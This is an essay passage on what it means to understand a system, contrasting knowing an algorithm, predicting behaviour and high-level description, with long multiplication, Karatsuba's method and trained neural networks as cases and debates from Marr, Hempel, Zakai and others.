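# What it means to understand a system: knowing the algorithm, predicting the behaviour, and describing it at a high level

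## The question, with multiplication and a trained network as the two cases

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about what it takes to understand a system, even when they have a full specification of it, meaning a description complete enough to compute everything the system will do. Someone with a full specification can work out what the system will do for any input by running it step by step. Does that person understand the system? Or does understanding also require a high-level description, which leaves out most of the parts but still gives a true and general account of what the system does and why?

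Philosophers have long asked what it means to understand something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars now think "understanding" is a better translation than "knowledge" for the Greek *episteme*, because Plato and Aristotle reserved the word for people who grasp how the parts of a subject fit together, or why something is so. Large neural networks have made the question practical, because engineers can list every number inside one, but few would say they grasp how it works. Multiplication is a useful comparison, since its algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) is short and most people learned it as children.

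### 47 times 36

The school method multiplies 47 by 36 digit by digit. Six sevens are 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. Six fours are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, so the first line is 282. The 3 in 36 stands for thirty, so the second line ends in 0. Three sevens are 21, so we write 1 to the left of the 0 and carry 2. Three fours are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, so the second line is 1410. The two lines add up to 1692.

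A person who can do this has the rule, which works for every pair of whole numbers. After working through one pair, the person also has a trace, which is the record of the steps for that pair. A trace for 47 × 36 gives the product of those two numbers, but by itself it doesn't give the product of 58 × 29.

A person may or may not also know some general facts about products. The answer to 47 × 36 must end in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42 and no other part of the multiplication affects the last digit. It must lie between 40 × 30 = 1200 and 50 × 40 = 2000. It must also pass a check called casting out nines. Every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. The digits of 36 add up to 9, so 36 is a multiple of nine and the product must be too. The digits of 1692 add up to 18, so it passes. These facts don't fully determine the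 answer. A pupil who swaps two digits and writes 1962 passes all three checks, and needs a tighter estimate, that the product must be below 50 × 36 = 1800, to find the mistake.

Order makes no difference either, so 36 × 47 is also 1692. But the working for 36 × 47 goes through 252 and 1440, while the working for 47 × 36 goes through 282 and 1410, and a pupil who looked only at the steps would have no reason to expect the totals to agree. A picture shows why they do, because turning 47 rows of 36 dots on their side gives 36 rows of 47.

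Why does the school rule work at all? Because one can split both numbers and multiply every piece by every piece:

47 × 36 = (40 + 7)(30 + 6) = 1200 + 240 + 210 + 42 = 1692

The line 282 is 240 + 42, and the line 1410 is 1200 + 210. Carrying just moves surplus tens into the next column. Someone could follow the rule all their life without noticing this.

### The same answer by halving and doubling

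Egyptian scribes multiplied by doubling, and a later version of their method, often called Russian peasant multiplication, needs no times table. To multiply 47 by 36, you write the numbers at the top of two columns. You halve the left-hand number, dropping any remainder, until it reaches 1, and double the right-hand number each time. Then you add up the right-hand numbers beside odd left-hand numbers.

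| Halve | Double | Add? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 36 | yes |
| 23 | 72 | yes |
| 11 | 144 | yes |
| 5 | 288 | yes |
| 2 | 576 | no |
| 1 | 1152 | yes |

The sum is 36 + 72 + 144 + 288 + 1152 = 1692. A child can learn this method in five minutes, but why it works is not obvious to most people.

If the left-hand number is even, halving it and doubling the right-hand number leaves the product unchanged. If it is odd, dropping the remainder after halving reduces the product by one copy of the right-hand number. For example, 47 × 36 is 23 × 72 plus 36. Adding the right-hand numbers beside odd numbers restores these missing copies. The row with 2 loses nothing because 2 is even, so 576 is not added.

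The two algorithms compute the same function, meaning the same pairing of inputs with outputs. How different they are depends on how closely one looks. Halving 47 repeatedly amounts to writing it in binary, as 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, so described coarsely, both methods break one number up by place value, multiply the other number by the pieces, and add. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, discusses a similar case while trying to define "algorithm" mathematically. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has one version that repeatedly subtracts one number from the other and another that takes the remainder in a single step. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but the reverse isn't true, because a program can find remainders some other way. Seiller concludes that one program implements many algorithms.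 If that is right, "which algorithm is it running?" can have several true answers, some coarser than others.

### What a trained network is

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. If a unit has inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so it outputs 0. If the second weight is 0.2 instead, it outputs 1.6. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A language model takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Language models also have some other operations between the layers, but those are no harder to write down.

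The weights start out random. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. The result is a learned system, one whose detailed steps come from training on data. People design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that emerge (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025).

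The trained network is still a full specification in the strictest sense. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (the weights, plus some other numbers that training adjusts). Anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. In principle a person could run it with a pencil, though just reading the parameters aloud, one per second, would take about 31,700 years. A description can be complete in this way without anyone feeling they grasp the processing, as Lillicrap and Kording (2019) remarked of much smaller networks in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*

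### Marr's three levels

A vocabulary for comparing the two cases comes from vision research. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) wanted to explain how a brain turns light on the retina into a useful description of the world. He argued that understanding an information-processing device completely requires understanding it at three levels. His main illustration is a supermarket cash register.

The top level describes what the device computes and why. A cash register adds prices, and Marr explains why it should add rather than multiply them by listing what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The order of the goods makes no difference. Splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately leaves the total the same, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr says these conditions define addition, but they don't quite, because taking the cube root of the sum of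 the cubes also satisfies all four. One would have to add a condition such as "two one-pound items cost two pounds". Even so, this kind of argument explains why addition is the right operation for the job without referring to the machine.

Marr's middle level is a representation of the inputs and outputs, and an algorithm that gets from one to the other, such as Arabic numerals and adding from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil and a cash register full of transistors may use the same algorithm, and Marr mentions a computer made from Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that never loses at noughts and crosses. The three levels are called function, algorithm and implementation for short.

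The levels constrain one another only loosely, though the choice of numerals greatly affects what is easy to compute. XLVII times XXXVI is the same function as 47 × 36, but the school method doesn't work on Roman numerals without changes. Marr thought the top level was the most important. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

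Multiplication can be described at all three levels. The function is to compute the product of two numbers, perhaps to find the total price of 47 tickets at £36 each. The algorithm could be long multiplication, halving and doubling, or one of many others. The implementation could be pencil and paper, or a chip.

Engineers know what they trained a large network to do, such as predict the next word, which gives them a good part of the top level. They also know the bottom level exactly. They mostly don't know the middle level, which is what the numbers passing between the layers stand for and what steps the network takes to get from a question to an answer.

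One can fairly object that the weights are themselves the algorithm, since they specify every step. Seiller grants that the full sequence of matrices (the tables that hold the weights) specifies a computation, but denies that it is informative as an algorithm, arguing that people also expect an algorithm to be intelligible and communicable. This is partly a decision about how to use the word "algorithm", and someone who thinks the mechanism is all there is to know need not accept it.

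### Two senses of "predict"

Marr complained that often the only way to tell whether an artificial intelligence program of the time would handle a particular case was to run it. This is not a problem if running a program counts as predicting it, since anyone who can run the program can then predict its behaviour perfectly.

In that sense, predicting means running a copy. Someone with Mistral's weights, the same settings and the same random draws can reproduce word for word what another copy will write. The random draws have to match because language models usually pick their next word partly by chance. This is predictive mastery, the ability to say correctly what the system will do for any input, by whatever means.

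In the other sense, predicting means knowing something about the output before the run. This requires a shortcut, a way to learn it with much less work than running the system. For example, multiplying the last digits of 47 and 36 is enough to show that their product ends in 2. A shortcut can also give the whole output. If a machine multiplies by adding up forty-seven 36s, a person can use long multiplication to get its exact answer from four small products and a little addition. But if the machine itself uses long multiplication, the person is running the machine's algorithm by hand. Whether a calculation is a shortcut therefore depends on the system being predicted.

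People can predict some of what a network will do before it runs. Regular users of a language model expect a question in French to get an answer in French, and they are nearly always right. But they learned this from earlier outputs, and could have learned it without knowing that the model has weights.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Someone who types 47 × 36 into a calculator knows that the answer is 1692 but may have no idea why. Philosophers also distinguish knowing from understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Duncan Pritchard, in which a person learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. The person now knows the cause, but Pritchard would still expect further questions until the person saw how the cause and the effect are connected.

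On the philosopher Alison Hills's account, the person would by then have gained a set of abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists six: following someone else's explanation, giving it in one's own words, drawing the conclusion from the reason, supplying the reason when given the conclusion, and doing each of the last two for a related case.

A related case is when a memorised rule stops working, which happens in halving and doubling if someone divides by three and trebles instead. The columns become 47, 15, 5, 1 and 36, 108, 324, 972, and the rule of adding the numbers beside odd numbers gives the wrong total. But a person who knows that the method works by putting back lost copies can find the new rule. The divisions leave remainders of 2, 0 and 2, and a 1 is left at the end, so the sum needs two 36s, no 108s, two 324s and one 972, which makes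 1692. Asking which numbers to add after the change is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened had an input or a part been different.

Philosophers often describe explanatory understanding, the grasp of why something is so, as a grasp of causes. This doesn't quite fit arithmetic, where nothing causes 1692 to be the product. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a broader notion for such cases, in which understanding why 2 × 2 = 4 may involve seeing what the fact depends on, even though nothing causes it. We can ask about both causal and non-causal dependence in a network, since its output depends physically on the chips that do the arithmetic and mathematically on its weights.

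Some philosophers think understanding why takes nothing special. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial", and Paulina Sliwa argues that ordinary knowledge of the right propositions is enough. More widely accepted is the view that the *feeling* of understanding is a poor guide to whether one understands. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and turn out to be wrong. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that the feeling and the understanding can each occur without the other. So an engineer's sense of being lost among a trillion weights does not prove that any understanding is missing, nor does feeling at home with long multiplication prove that one understands it.

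### Five views

People can agree on everything so far and still answer the opening question differently. Some think a person understands a system if they know what its parts are, how they work and what the system is for, even if many details remain unknown. Others think anyone who can correctly predict what a system will do fully understands it. Others require the ability to see consequences without running the calculation, so someone who can only carry out the steps does not yet understand. Some think that certain explanations exist only at a high level, and that a person could follow every part through every step and still miss them. And some doubt that a high-level description always exists, because it may be impossible to recover what certain systems do from any description much shorter than the full specification.

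## The view that knowing the mechanism is enough

A car mechanic knows what the pistons, valves and spark plugs in an engine do, and that the engine is there to turn the wheels. The mechanic doesn't know where any particular droplet of fuel will burn, but most people would still say the mechanic understands the engine. The first of the five views applies the same standard to every system, including a neural network with a trillion parameters. It holds that anyone who knows the parts, the rules they follow and the purpose of the whole understands the system.

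In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) defend this view against scientists and companies who say that nobody understands how neural networks work. They compare such claims to mysterianism, the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. They consider that idea out of place for a machine that people designed, whatever its merits as a claim about minds.

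### The case for the view

Engineers chose the units of a network, the connections between them and the rule for training them, so they know the mechanism. They also know what the network is for and what function they trained it to approximate, such as matching each photograph to the right label. Training only changes the values of the network's parameters and adds no new kind of part.

People can understand a system without being able to predict it, so the engineers may understand the network even though they often can't say what it will do next. Guest and colleagues give the example of a double pendulum, a rod swinging from a pivot with a second rod hanging from its end. Physicists understand this system, and a physics student can derive its equations of motion from Newton's laws. But if you release it twice from what looks like the same position, a tiny difference in the starting angle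 grows until the two motions look nothing alike.

The double pendulum shows that one can understand a system without being able to predict it, but the example fits networks less well than it seems to. Prediction fails for the pendulum because nobody can measure the starting angle exactly. Engineers know every number in a network exactly and can run a copy, so when they say they don't understand it, they usually want to know something else. Physicists also know more about a double pendulum than its equations. For example, they know it can't gain energy by itself, so if it is released from low enough, neither rod will ever swing over the top.

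Another argument starts from logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose we want the chance that a student passes an exam after x hours of study. The formula is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

where μ is the number of hours at which the chance is one half, and s sets how gradually the chance rises. If μ is 10 and s is 2, a student who studies for 6 hours has a 12% chance of passing, and one who studies for 14 hours has an 88% chance. Statisticians choose μ and s to fit the results of past students, and nobody finds this mysterious. A unit in a neural network does much the same calculation on the weighted total of its inputs. If we understand one unit, Guest and colleagues ask, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?" The question is among the passages that Alon Zakai (2026), whose fields are neuroscience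 and computer science, quotes in a long reply on his blog, kripken.

Guest and colleagues think the amount of data is what has changed since the small networks of the 1980s. In a passage quoted in a post on an Italian mailing list, they count nine thousand data points in 1988, 14 million in a well-known collection of photographs in 2018, and nearly everything on the internet by 2025. They accept that we don't understand the data a network has compressed and stored, but they compare this to a library that scans its books and adds a search function. Readers may have a lot to learn from the books, but the paper and the search function aren't the interesting part.

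The mailing-list post differs slightly. Its writer agrees that networks are comprehensible, since anyone who reruns the formulas will get the same result, but says that giant networks are not *reproducible*, because almost nobody has the computers to repeat the training. This is a real difference from a pendulum, but it is a difference in the computing power required, and a defender of the view can accept it.

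Finally, Guest and colleagues complain that when people say nobody understands networks, they aren't using "understanding" as a technical term. They think the word serves to sell AI by making it seem mysterious. The complaint has some merit, because anyone who says this should be able to say what we would know if we did understand networks.

### Zakai's reply

Zakai answers that we would know the algorithm, the middle of Marr's three levels. He agrees that engineers already know the other two.

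His main example is a traditional, hand-written chess engine. Suppose you want to beat one. Knowing that its purpose is to win at chess and that it runs on a computer doesn't help much. But if you learn that it looks only three moves ahead, you can prepare a threat that takes four moves to arrive, and it won't respond until too late. If you learn that it plays only from a list of memorised positions, you can make odd moves until the game leaves the list. Even if you had the source code, you would search it for facts like these.

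A defender could say that the search depth is part of the mechanism, so anyone who really knew the code would know it. That is fair for an engine in which a programmer set the depth. But people who train a chess network only give it positions and good moves. They don't specify whether it should memorise or calculate, so they can have every weight and still not know whether it looks ahead. If knowing the mechanism includes knowing this, nobody knows the mechanism of most large networks. Otherwise, someone can know a chess network's whole mechanism and still not know how to beat the network.

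The same problem affects the argument that we understand networks because we built them. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges writes that people certainly understand a network's mathematics, the training procedure and the goal of training, but not the result. Engineers normally reverse-engineer other people's machines because the makers won't explain them, but Gyges points out that they have to reverse-engineer neural networks they made themselves. Gyges considers "just statistics" an accurate description of a network, but about as informative as saying that a river is just water.

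Zakai made up a fantasy character called Crevyzik and asked a language model to describe a scene in which a soldier shouts at Crevyzik to run. The model did so correctly, though the name had presumably never appeared in its training text. It may identify which words are names and then treat every name alike, as algebra treats x, or it may do something cruder, and knowing how each unit works doesn't tell us which. Researchers have found some algorithms inside networks, but only for a small part of what large networks do.

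In response to the idea that only the stored data are unknown, Zakai argues that a language model is far smaller than the text it trained on, so it has to compress the text, and compression takes an algorithm. He quotes the writer Ted Chiang's example of a file containing a million worked examples of arithmetic. The best way to shrink the file would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. The program could reproduce every example and also do sums that were not in the file. If training has produced something like this program inside a network, then part of what the network stores is an algorithm.

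Zakai also imagines a database of chess positions and their results. When someone asks about a position that isn't there, the program tries every continuation two moves deep and returns what it finds. Nothing shows the user whether an answer comes from an old game or from a calculation. A library's search function is different, because people wrote it and know what it does. This seems a good reply to the library comparison, since training also produced the network's way of retrieving things.

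Zakai concedes that knowing a system's purpose and parts gives a fundamental kind of understanding, and that this doesn't require knowing or predicting everything. He agrees that saying "we don't understand our models" can be a way to push up a company's valuation, and that it is a bad reason to think the models are conscious. He doesn't think Guest and colleagues' definition of understanding is wrong, but he thinks scientists also use the word in other valid ways, and that in ordinary use understanding is a matter of degree.

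So both sides could agree that engineers know the parts and purpose of a chess network, and mostly don't know how it picks a move. Whether they call this understanding still matters, because "we understand it" suggests to most people that the important questions have answers. Zakai's example is an app that counts carbohydrates for people with diabetes. He wouldn't use one without knowing whether its figures come from a table that experts have checked, and he couldn't work that out from knowing what the app is for.

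### One unit and a great many

Zakai's more technical answer to the argument from logistic regression is that many units can compute things that one unit can't. A sorting task from Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows this. A machine has to accept red cylinders and blue boxes, and reject red boxes and blue cylinders. We describe each block by two numbers, one for colour (1 for red, 0 for blue) and one for shape (1 for a cylinder, 0 for a box). A single unit accepts a block if the weighted sum of its two numbers is above a threshold.

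A blue box has a total of 0, so the threshold must be below 0 for the unit to accept it. The unit must reject red boxes and blue cylinders, so being red and being a cylinder must each lower the total to the threshold or below. But a red cylinder gets both deductions, so it has the lowest total of all, and the unit rejects it when it should accept it. No choice of weights works. Three units can do the job if one responds only to red cylinders, another only to blue boxes, and a third accepts the block when either of them responds.

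A network with enough units and a way to feed its outputs back in can in principle carry out any algorithm, a property called Turing completeness. A logistic regression is far more limited, so understanding one leaves nearly every question about what a large network computes unanswered. Zakai adds that nobody knows whether a network can learn all these algorithms through training or only some of them.

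But the sorting example also helps defenders of this view. Anyone who understands the single units can work out the three-unit machine in a minute, just as someone who understands wheels, pedals and chains can work out a bicycle. So a machine can do things that none of its parts can do alone and still be easy to understand. If large networks are hard to understand, there must be another reason.

Søgaard looks for that reason. Here, a network is opaque if experts who inspect it can't generally say why a given input leads to a given output. To test whether some property of networks causes opacity, Søgaard takes a model everyone finds easy to follow, such as a short list of yes-or-no questions, and adds the property. If the model becomes opaque, the property is enough to cause it.

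Most of the properties usually blamed for making networks hard to understand pass this test. Networks work with continuous quantities, but so does a rule about people over a certain height and age. Networks are also nonlinear, which roughly means that their response can bend or jump, as income tax can when earnings rise. Søgaard chains two nonlinear rules together: if x is above 30, replace it with 3x + 4, and if the result is above 15, multiply it by 4 and add 3. This turns 10 into 10, 20 into 83 and 40 into 499, which people can follow with a little patience. The units inside a network often represent nothing that has a name, but people cope well with combined quantities such as momentum, which is mass times velocity.

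The result of training often depends on the order of the examples. Søgaard thinks this makes it hard to explain how a network got its weights, but not how the finished network works. Because weights start out random, a network has a minute chance of starting with exactly the weights that another network reached by training. The two networks would then be equally easy or hard to understand.

The remaining possible cause of opacity is size. Nobody could follow a list of a million nested questions, even though each question is simple. Someone can explain why a program classed a short film review as positive by saying that eight favourable words outweighed four unfavourable ones. With thousands of words of different weights, nobody can keep the explanation in mind. Søgaard acknowledges having no proof that size is the only cause, but has found no small model that is opaque in this sense.

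These results partly support both sides. Guest and colleagues are right that neural networks are not a special case, since a long enough list of simple questions is just as opaque. Søgaard also says that every step inside a network is explicit and could be printed out. But Søgaard would answer the question "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?" by saying that people can't keep track of that many. Opacity also doesn't require the computing power that Zakai stresses, since a huge model that only adds up weighted inputs is opaque even though it can't sort the coloured blocks.

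Size alone doesn't make a system hard to understand, however. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million single-digit products, but nobody finds the method opaque, because it repeats the same few rules, such as the times table and carrying. People get overwhelmed when they have to keep many *different* things in mind. A trillion parameters are a trillion separate numbers, and as far as anyone can tell by looking, each one might matter.

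### Multiplication as the best case

If knowing the mechanism is ever enough, it should be enough for long multiplication, which has few parts, simple rules, a purpose everyone knows and an easy proof that it works. But a short rule can have consequences that are hard to see. Zakai, who agrees that physicists understand a double pendulum, points out that they knew how single particles move long before they understood gases. He also mentions the Mandelbrot set, which comes from a one-line rule that starts from 0 and repeatedly squares the current number and adds a fixed number c. If c is 1, the sequence is 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and grows without limit. If c is −1, it alternates between 0 and −1 forever. The set consists of all the numbers c, including complex numbers, for which the sequence stays within bounds. Plotted as points on a plane, these numbers form endlessly detailed shapes that nobody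 could easily have guessed from the rule.

Something similar happened with multiplication. In the 1950s the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov began to ask how much work multiplication requires. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers take n² digit products. Kolmogorov conjectured that the work must grow at least in proportion to n² for any method. According to *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, he reasoned that people had been multiplying for about 4,000 years and would have found a better method by then.

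Kolmogorov presented the conjecture at a seminar in Moscow in the autumn of 1960. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, refuted it within a week. In *The complexity of computations* (1995), Karatsuba recalled that he had been trying to prove that multiplication needs at least a certain amount of work, but found that his approach gave a faster method. Kolmogorov was "very agitated" when he heard. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, Kolmogorov then wrote up the result and submitted it for publication in Karatsuba's name, and Karatsuba learned of the paper only when the printed copies arrived in the post.

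The school method finds 47 × 36 from four digit products, which are 4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6. Karatsuba's method needs only three products:

4 × 3 = 12

7 × 6 = 42

(4 + 7) × (3 + 6) = 11 × 9 = 99

The 12 counts hundreds and the 42 counts units. To get the number of tens, we need 4 × 6 + 7 × 3. But 99 is the sum of all four of the school method's products, so we can subtract the two we already have, and 99 − 12 − 42 = 45. The answer is therefore

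1200 + 450 + 42 = 1692

The school method gets the 450 by adding 240 and 210. Karatsuba's method finds the 450 without finding either of them. (Strictly, 11 × 9 isn't a product of single digits, but a version that uses differences instead of sums avoids this.)

Saving one product out of four is not worth the extra adding and subtracting for numbers this small. For longer numbers, one can apply the trick repeatedly, splitting each number in half, then splitting the halves, and so on. Multiplying two four-digit numbers then takes 9 digit products instead of 16. Each time the length doubles, the number of products triples instead of quadrupling, so for n-digit numbers it grows roughly as n^1.585. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes fewer than 57,000 digit products instead of a million. The programming language Python switches to Karatsuba's method at around 630 digits.

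Later mathematicians improved on Karatsuba's method, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one in which the number of steps grows as n log n, only slightly faster than n. Most experts suspected that this was the limit. In September 2026 an AI system at OpenAI found a method that beats it. The blogger vitalik.eth (2026) explains how it works in *What AI math is like*, and notes that it helps only with numbers far too large for practical use.

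Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network, produced a similar surprise. The textbook method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found a method with a lower exponent in the late 1960s, and the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent could come down to 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4.

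So a person can fully understand an algorithm and still be wrong about the function it computes. Kolmogorov certainly knew how and why long multiplication works. He also had everything he needed to find the faster method, because it starts by splitting both numbers in the same way as long multiplication.

A defender of the mechanism view has a good answer to this. Kolmogorov understood long multiplication completely, and knew that it takes n² digit products. His mistake was about other ways to multiply, including ones that nobody had invented. A mechanic can understand a petrol engine without knowing whether someone could build a more efficient one. Likewise, an engineer can understand a network without knowing whether a smaller one could do the same job.

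The answer narrows the claim, because knowing a mechanism now gives understanding of that mechanism but not necessarily of what it computes. For long multiplication this is a small concession. The answer doesn't help much with the chess network, because whether the network looks ahead is a question about that network, not about others. A chess player who knows how far ahead the opponent looks can use that knowledge to win, which makes looking ahead unlike the path of a droplet of fuel, though the defender can still call both details. A mechanic can ignore the droplets because the engine runs much the same wherever each one burns.

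## The view that accurate prediction is enough

On the view that accurate prediction is enough, someone who can predict a system's behaviour accurately understands the system, even if they know little about its parts and can't say how their method of prediction works. Someone else may know every part of the system and still be unable to predict what it will do.

Few philosophers defend this view as a general theory, but some scientists work by it. The neuroscientist Jack Gallant is famous for using brain scans to work out what pictures people are looking at. Gessell reports in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience* that when someone asked Gallant in 2016 about explaining mental processes through brain activity, he replied that he didn't care about explaining.

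### Hempel on explaining and predicting

The best-known philosophical argument for tying explanation to prediction, in Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), starts with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops slightly at first because the heat reaches the glass before the mercury, so the tube expands and the mercury has more room. Then the mercury warms up too, and it rises quickly because it expands much more than glass does.

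The explanation combines facts about the situation, such as the hot water and the glass tube, with general laws about how heat travels and how materials expand. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for such an explanation. The event must follow logically from the facts and laws, the laws must be needed to derive it, the explanation must be testable, and the facts and laws must be true.

Anyone who knew the same facts and laws beforehand could have predicted what the mercury would do. So explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know the outcome. Hempel and Oppenheim add that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction.

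This view gives understanding only a small role. The philosopher Michael Scriven had argued that an explanation connects something puzzling to what a person already understands. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, replies that words like "comprehensible" belong to psychology or to the practical side of explaining, not to logic. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, reads him as holding that whether people understand an event through an explanation depends on their beliefs and mental abilities. Hempel did allow that an explanation gives understanding in one sense, by showing that the event was to be expected.

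But Hempel didn't think that prediction was enough. He held that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction, and doubted that every good prediction is an explanation, because an explanation needs general laws. One of his examples comes from Galileo. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots furthest when it points up at 45 degrees. A character in Galileo's dialogue remarks that understanding *why* is worth far more than the gunners' reports. If we ignore the air, a shot at speed v and angle θ over level ground travels

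v² sin(2θ) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The sine is largest when 2θ is 90 degrees, so the best angle is 45. The formula also shows that shots at 40 and 50 degrees land in the same place, which Galileo thought nobody might ever have observed.

### The flagpole

However, a prediction derived from a law isn't always an explanation. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 / tan 30° = 17.3 metres long. Someone who can measure only the shadow can reverse the calculation to find the pole's height, 17.3 × tan 30° = 10 metres. Both calculations use true facts and a true law, and meet all four conditions. Yet the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round.

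*Robert Marchand is not only a good cyclist at his age* (2017), a post on a philosophy blog, gives the philosopher Wesley Salmon's reason. Sunlight has to pass the pole before it reaches the ground, and the pole blocks some of it. The pole causes the shadow, and Hempel's conditions don't mention causes. According to the post, some philosophers regard the example as fatal to Hempel's theory, but Hempel never revised the theory.

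Hempel had noticed a similar case. A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing over and back, and a formula gives the time from the length or the length from the time. People readily say that the length explains the time, perhaps because we can change the length to control the time. Hempel objected that we can also change the time whenever we like, by changing the length, so common sense gives no clear reason to prefer one direction. But he assumed that the pendulum stays in one place. On the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same pendulum would take nearly five seconds although its length had not changed, so it is hard to believe that the time explains the length.

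Someone who thinks prediction is enough can accept all this and ask for more predictions. Cutting a metre off the pole shortens the shadow by 1.7 metres, but shining a lamp on the end of the shadow leaves the pole as it is. A person who thought the shadow fixed the height of the pole would wrongly expect the lamp to change it. So perhaps accurate prediction is enough if it also covers what would happen if someone interfered with the system. The flagpole example refutes only the claim that any accurate prediction is enough. For a neural network with public weights, these further predictions are easy to get, because anyone can change an input or a weight and run the network.

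The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks would still object. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, describes their example of an oracle, a perfect predictor that gives no hint of how it gets its answers. De Regt and Dieks deny that an oracle would count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp where the predictions come from and have a feel for what the theory implies (the physicist Paul Dirac proposed a similar test). One practical reason to think a scientist with an oracle would miss this is that an oracle only helps people who already know what to ask.

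### Feynman's Maya astronomer

In lectures at Cornell in 1964, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined a conversation between a Maya astronomer and a student. The astronomer predicts eclipses by arithmetic and never asks what the moon is. The student suggests that the things in the sky might be balls of rock going around, and that one could calculate how they move. The astronomer asks how accurately the student can predict eclipses, but the student hasn't developed the idea that far. The astronomer replies that the arithmetic is therefore better, and that there is no reason to pay attention to the student's idea.

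Real Maya astronomers had arithmetic like this. The Dresden Codex, one of the few Maya books to survive, lists dates over about 33 years when an eclipse might happen. Most are 177 days apart (six lunar months) and some are 148 days apart (five), with an average gap of about 173.3 days. Astronomers now know why the table works, but nobody needs the explanation to use it. The moon's orbit is tilted by about five degrees, so at most new moons its shadow misses the earth. An eclipse can happen only when the sun is near one of the two points where its path in the sky crosses the moon's, and the sun reaches one of these points every 173.3 days.

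But the table doesn't help us work out what would happen if the moon's orbit were not tilted (there would be an eclipse somewhere on earth at every new moon), or predict eclipses on Jupiter. The student's idea could eventually help with both, but the astronomer was about to reject it because it did not yet predict eclipses as well as the table did.

The story leaves open why the student's idea is valuable. Feynman thought that two theories with exactly the same predictions could differ in value because they suggest different guesses about what to try next. A defender of prediction can reply that a good guess is one that leads to more and better predictions. If so, the astronomer was wrong to consider only eclipses and only present accuracy. Thinking about what the moon is would then be a way to improve predictions, and people could do without it if another way worked as well.

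### Networks that forecast the weather

For decades, weather forecasters have divided the atmosphere into boxes and used the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned to forecast from 39 years of past weather instead of using these equations. It takes in the world's weather now and six hours ago, and predicts the weather six hours from now. Feeding each prediction back in, for 40 steps in all, gives a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

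GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a given height and number of days ahead. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast, which forecasts a range of possible outcomes, was more accurate than the Centre's equivalent on 97% of 1,320 measures. The Centre began running its own neural network alongside its physics model in February 2025, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext 2, which was more accurate than its previous model on 99.9% of the combinations of variable and forecast length that Google tested.

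These networks still depend heavily on physics. Weather services combined measurements with a physics model to produce the records GraphCast learned from, and they prepare the starting point for each forecast in much the same way. But for someone who just wants to know whether it will rain on Thursday, it is hard to say what a good network leaves out.

A forecaster might want to know why a storm will turn north. The network outputs maps of pressure and wind, and the forecaster may see an area of high pressure blocking the storm's path. This is a good explanation from ordinary meteorology, and it would also apply to maps from a physics model. But it doesn't explain why the network predicted high pressure there. The forecaster has used the network to understand something about the weather, but understands almost nothing about the network itself.

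### Better predictions of the brain

The forecaster could explain the storm because meteorologists already had a theory of how air moves. Neuroscientists have no comparable theory of the brain, so a network that only predicts helps them less. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares neuroscientists to the astronomers who spent a thousand years predicting the planets' motions with epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles.

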